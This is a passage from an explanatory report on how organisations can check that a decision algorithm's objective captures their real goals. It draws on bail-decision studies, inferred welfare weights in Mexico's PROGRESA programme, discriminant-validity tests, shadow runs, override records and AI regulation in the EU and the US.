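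Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues checked how the model's choices would have affected outcomes it was not trained to predict. Every category of crime they examined would have fallen, including violent crime. The model could also achieve gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. So the judges weren't accepting more missed court appearances to prevent violence or to treat racial groups more equally, at least not successfully.

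Any organisation can copy this check by listing the goals its staff might be pursuing, finding a recorded outcome for each, and scoring the model's choices and the staff's choices on all of them. If the model does worse than the staff on one of these goals, that goal may be missing from the objective. The check can't cover goals that leave no record, such as sparing a defendant's children from foster care.

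### Whether any goals could justify a judge's decisions

The bail study compared a single model with the judges as a group. Rambachan (2021) points out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that this assumes the judges all had the same goals and information. He tests each judge separately, asking whether her decisions would make sense under at least one set of goals from a broad class.

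A judge in this class wants to avoid both releasing people who then miss court and jailing people who would have turned up. She may give these two errors any relative weight. That weight determines a cut-off, and she jails everyone whose risk she believes is above it. She may also use information missing from the records, but only to judge the risk.

Her decisions fail the test if no cut-off fits them. Suppose she released some defendants with long criminal records, and 45 per cent of them missed court. Her cut-off must be at least 45 per cent, or she would have jailed some of them. Suppose she also jailed some defendants with short records, at most 30 per cent of whom would have missed court. Her cut-off then can't be above 30 per cent. Whichever error she minds more, she could have done better by jailing more people with long records and releasing more with short ones.

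The figure of 30 per cent comes from comparing her with a more lenient judge. Suppose each sees 100 similar defendants with short records. The lenient judge releases 95, of whom 10 miss court. Even if the 5 he jailed would all have missed it too, at most 15 in 100 such defendants would miss court if all were released. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 6 miss court, so at most 9 of the 30 she jailed, or 30 per cent, would have missed it.

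Rambachan proves that the test needs limits on both the judge's preferences and the missing outcomes. If her cut-off can vary with every fact in the file, such as the length of a defendant's record, any pattern of decisions will pass the test. If the jailed defendants could have had any level of risk, she may have known exactly who would abscond. A researcher therefore has to state which facts may affect the judge's preferences and which may affect only her predictions. Rambachan suggests basing this choice on earlier research or on what the law allows judges to consider, or trying several versions.

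He applied the test to the 25 New York judges who heard the most cases, 243,118 in all.

| Facts that may change a judge's cut-off | Judges whose decisions no cut-off explains |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

A looser test should flag fewer judges, so the last row is probably higher because Rambachan grouped defendants differently in each version. All the figures are conservative because they are corrected for the false alarms that come with testing 25 judges. Without that correction they would be 48 to 56 per cent. Courthouse News quotes the same minimum of 20 per cent from the version published in 2024.

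The judges made most of their mistakes on defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, treating the two groups too much alike. Rambachan then simulated letting an algorithm decide for the judges who had failed the test. He scored the results by a weighted average of missed appearances and detention, making the least favourable assumptions about missing outcomes. Automating only the extreme cases never did worse than the judges and did up to 20 per cent better. With some weights, automating every case did up to 25 per cent worse, so using a model to find judges' errors does not establish that it should replace them.

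The test reduces the problem of omitted payoffs but doesn't remove it. It allows for private information about risk, but not for private reasons to be lenient. A judge who releases a risky father because nobody else can look after his children will seem mistaken if the file doesn't mention the children. Passing the test shows only that some set of preferences in the class could justify what a judge did, not that she decides well.

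### Weights implied by a cash-transfer programme

In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight start with a policy's choices, treat them as correct, and calculate what values would lead to them. They apply this method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families who sent their children to school and to health check-ups. The government introduced it first in villages chosen at random, so researchers can estimate how much it helped different kinds of household.

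The method assumes that a household's priority equals its welfare weight multiplied by its benefit. The benefit is a weighted sum of the effects on several outcomes, such as consumption and schooling. In a hypothetical case, suppose a payment does 10 units of good for an Indigenous family and 6 for another family, and the programme gives the Indigenous family 1.2 times the other's priority. The Indigenous family's welfare weight is then 1.2 × 6 / 10 = 0.72 times the other family's. The programme favours the Indigenous family, but by less than it would if it weighted everyone's benefit equally.

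Björkegren and colleagues found this pattern in the real programme. PROGRESA gave Indigenous households priority, but these households also benefited more, so the implied weight on their welfare was lower than on that of other households. Anyone who looked only at the list of recipients would have concluded that the weight was higher.

This doesn't mean that officials cared less about Indigenous families, because they designed the programme before anyone had measured its effects and could not have known how much more these families would gain. The implied weights describe what the policy did, and they are only as reliable as the estimated effects. Their main use is to give managers something definite to accept or reject. Few officials would have written down 0.72, and many would want to change the rule if they saw that number.

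### Habits and errors in old decisions

The Mexican study assumes that past choices were right and infers the values behind them. The bail study instead started with assumed values and used them to infer which choices were mistakes. The same records can support either interpretation. Suppose inspectors mostly visit the north of the city because their office is there, and an average visit prevents 0.5 illnesses in the north and 1.0 in the south. An analyst who treats their choices as correct will conclude that the department values a northern diner's health at least twice as much as a southern diner's.

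People also make choices they would not defend on reflection. For example, an algorithm might learn to predict a radiologist's quick diagnoses when the hospital would prefer her considered judgement (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023, *The Inversion Problem*). Predicting who will miss court is also hard, even for experienced judges, because people reason poorly about probabilities (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). In the bail study, a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that some of their departures from their usual practice were noise rather than insight.

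Old decisions can also contain bias. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated that two-thirds of the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates in New York came from the release decisions rather than from differences in risk. An analyst who treated every regularity in those decisions as a goal would write this bias into the objective.

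Official priority rules are easier to read than individual decisions, but they may not reveal much more about trade-offs. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes research on American housing vouchers, where the priority categories combined local ties and health needs with ideas about who deserves help. Such categories suggest what officials value, but not how much of one goal they would give up for another. A department should therefore ask managers whether they endorse an inferred weight before putting it into a formula.

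### What else a score predicts

A team can also test the model itself by checking whether its score predicts something it should not. This is a test of what psychologists call *discriminant validity*. A depression questionnaire, for example, should not measure anxiety. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns the idea into a statistical test for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes.

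The team names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the goal, and one impermissible outcome. The test then compares how well the score predicts each outcome. Developers fit a score to one outcome, so to keep the comparison fair, Coston first recalibrates the score separately for every outcome.

Suppose half of a city's restaurants get a high score and half get a low one. Inspectors find violations at 60 per cent of the high scorers and 20 per cent of the low scorers. The owner was born abroad at 70 per cent of the high scorers and 10 per cent of the low scorers. If a share p of a group has some feature, predicting p for everyone in the group gives an average squared error of p × (1 − p). For violations, the error is (0.24 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.20. For birthplace, it is (0.21 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.15, so the score predicts whether the owner was born abroad better than it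 predicts violations.

A model passes only if the data show with high confidence that its error is lower on every permissible outcome than on the impermissible one. A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure, which may only mean that the sample was too small. When Coston tried the test on university admissions, the model passed for gender but not for race. She argues that if a model fails, the team should reconsider what the model predicts instead of adding a penalty for unfairness to it.

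The test detects only problems that somebody thought to name. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost might well have passed a test with cost as the permissible outcome and race as the impermissible one. A better test would have treated poor health as permissible and high cost as impermissible. Similarly, Coston notes that a British model meant to find welfare fraud was trained on claims that contained any inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. If caseworkers recorded which inaccuracies were deliberate, the department could test whether the score predicts fraud better than it predicts honest mistakes.

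### Trial runs before launch

Managers often find it easier to object to a particular choice than to a formula. Before launch, a team can run the objective on last year's cases and collect the ones where the model's choices differed from the staff's. For example, if the model and the inspectors each picked 100 restaurants to visit and 70 were the same, 30 were picked only by the model and 30 only by the inspectors. The team can pair each restaurant from one group with one from the other, then ask managers which of the two they would visit and why, without revealing who picked which.

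If managers keep choosing the inspectors' restaurant and mentioning that it supplies a school, the objective is probably missing a goal. If they mostly choose the model's restaurant, the inspectors were probably mistaken. If they split evenly and give a different reason each time, the two choices may be about equally good.

Cases where everybody agreed also need checking, because the model and the staff may share a fault. Reading 50 random cases gives a 92 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects one case in 20, but only about a 40 per cent chance of finding one that affects one in 100. Having the computer produce the highest-scoring result it can makes rare faults easier to find. This would have shown the designers of the website in the earlier example that the best score left diversity and well-being at zero.

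The team should then run a sensitivity analysis on the whole list by varying the weights within the range managers find plausible and counting how many restaurants on it change. It can also vary the target and count the changes again. In the hospital study, this would have shown that ranking patients by cost selected a very different group from ranking them by chronic conditions.

In a *shadow run*, the model scores new cases as they arrive, but staff decide as usual without seeing the scores. This can reveal that some data arrive too late, or that the model selects far more cases than staff can handle. With a shadow run, Amsterdam might have noticed that Smart Check would increase investigations, and noticed it before any applicant had to hand over bank statements. But somebody would still have had to examine the cases to find out which selections were wrong.

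A shadow run can't show whether people will act on the scores or what happens when they do. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The tool predicted treatment effects, as many researchers advise, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. Liu and colleagues also suggest that staff who disagree with a tool's goals may disregard its information, which is a reason to show staff the objective before launch.

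Only a trial that measures the final goal can settle whether the whole system works. Liu and colleagues report that data-driven advising raised the graduation rate at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points in a randomised trial. The trial took six years, so most organisations will have to launch on weaker evidence and keep checking.

### Checks after launch

Once a model is in use, staff who override it should choose a reason from a short list and add a sentence of their own. The list might separate "I know something about this case that the model doesn't" from "the prediction seems right, but something else matters more". The first is a reason to improve the data, and the second is a reason to improve the objective. Staff may give a respectable reason for a lazy choice, so someone should compare a sample of the overridden cases with what happened later.

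Override records still miss any goal that staff also overlook. A department can look for those by measuring, on a random sample of cases, the goals left out of the target. Asking every owner how many hours an inspection took may be too expensive, but asking 100 is enough for a useful average. If the answers typically differ from the average by about two hours, the estimate will usually be within 0.4 hours of the truth. Rare harms need a larger sample, because even if none of 100 sampled inspections caused a worker to lose her job, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

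The sample should include restaurants that the model didn't pick, because the department may fall furthest short of an omitted goal there. It should also decide beforehand what result would make it revise the objective. Otherwise managers can explain away each bad result.

### The checks in order

Managers should write down their goals before they see the model's choices, or they may adjust the goals to fit. After that, it makes sense to begin with checks that use old records and put nobody at risk.

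| Step | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the goals, the target, the known omissions and the results that would count as failure | Advised; experiments show only that prompting produces longer lists of goals |
| 2. Score the model's choices and past decisions on every recorded outcome | Researchers have done this with real bail records |
| 3. Test whether any plausible goals could explain the past decisions | Demonstrated on New York judges; needs many cases and nearly random assignment |
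| 4. Infer the weights behind past decisions and ask managers whether they accept them | Researchers have inferred weights in Mexico; asking managers is only advised |
| 5. Test whether the score predicts something it must not | Demonstrated on admissions and criminal justice data |
| 6. Review disputed cases, look at the highest-scoring result, and vary the weights and target | Advised; varying the weights is standard practice in decision analysis |
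| 7. Do a shadow run | Advised |
| 8. Run a randomised trial against current practice and a simple rule | Trials elsewhere have revealed both real gains and tools that staff ignored |
| 9. Record the reasons for overrides and measure omitted goals on a random sample | Advised; tax agencies already use random audits to estimate what targeted ones miss |

"Demonstrated" here means only that researchers have shown these methods can find faults in real data. Apparently nobody has compared organisations that followed such a procedure with others that did not. A small department can skip steps 3 and 4, which need large datasets and a statistician. Steps 1, 6 and 9 need little more than staff time.

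### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes many models that affect people's access to jobs, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the developer must document the system's intended purpose and "what the system is designed to optimise for", test the system against measures chosen in advance, and tell users how accurate it is. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

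The United States has no equivalent federal law, but its federal agencies must follow M-25-21, a memorandum the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. For AI that strongly affects people's rights or safety, an agency must state the intended purpose and expected benefit, test the system before use and monitor it afterwards. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

These rules make a specification easier to check, but an organisation could comply with them and still choose the wrong target. The developer of the hospital algorithm could have truthfully reported that it predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. But a document stating that the system optimised for cost would at least have let a doctor ask why it did not predict illness.
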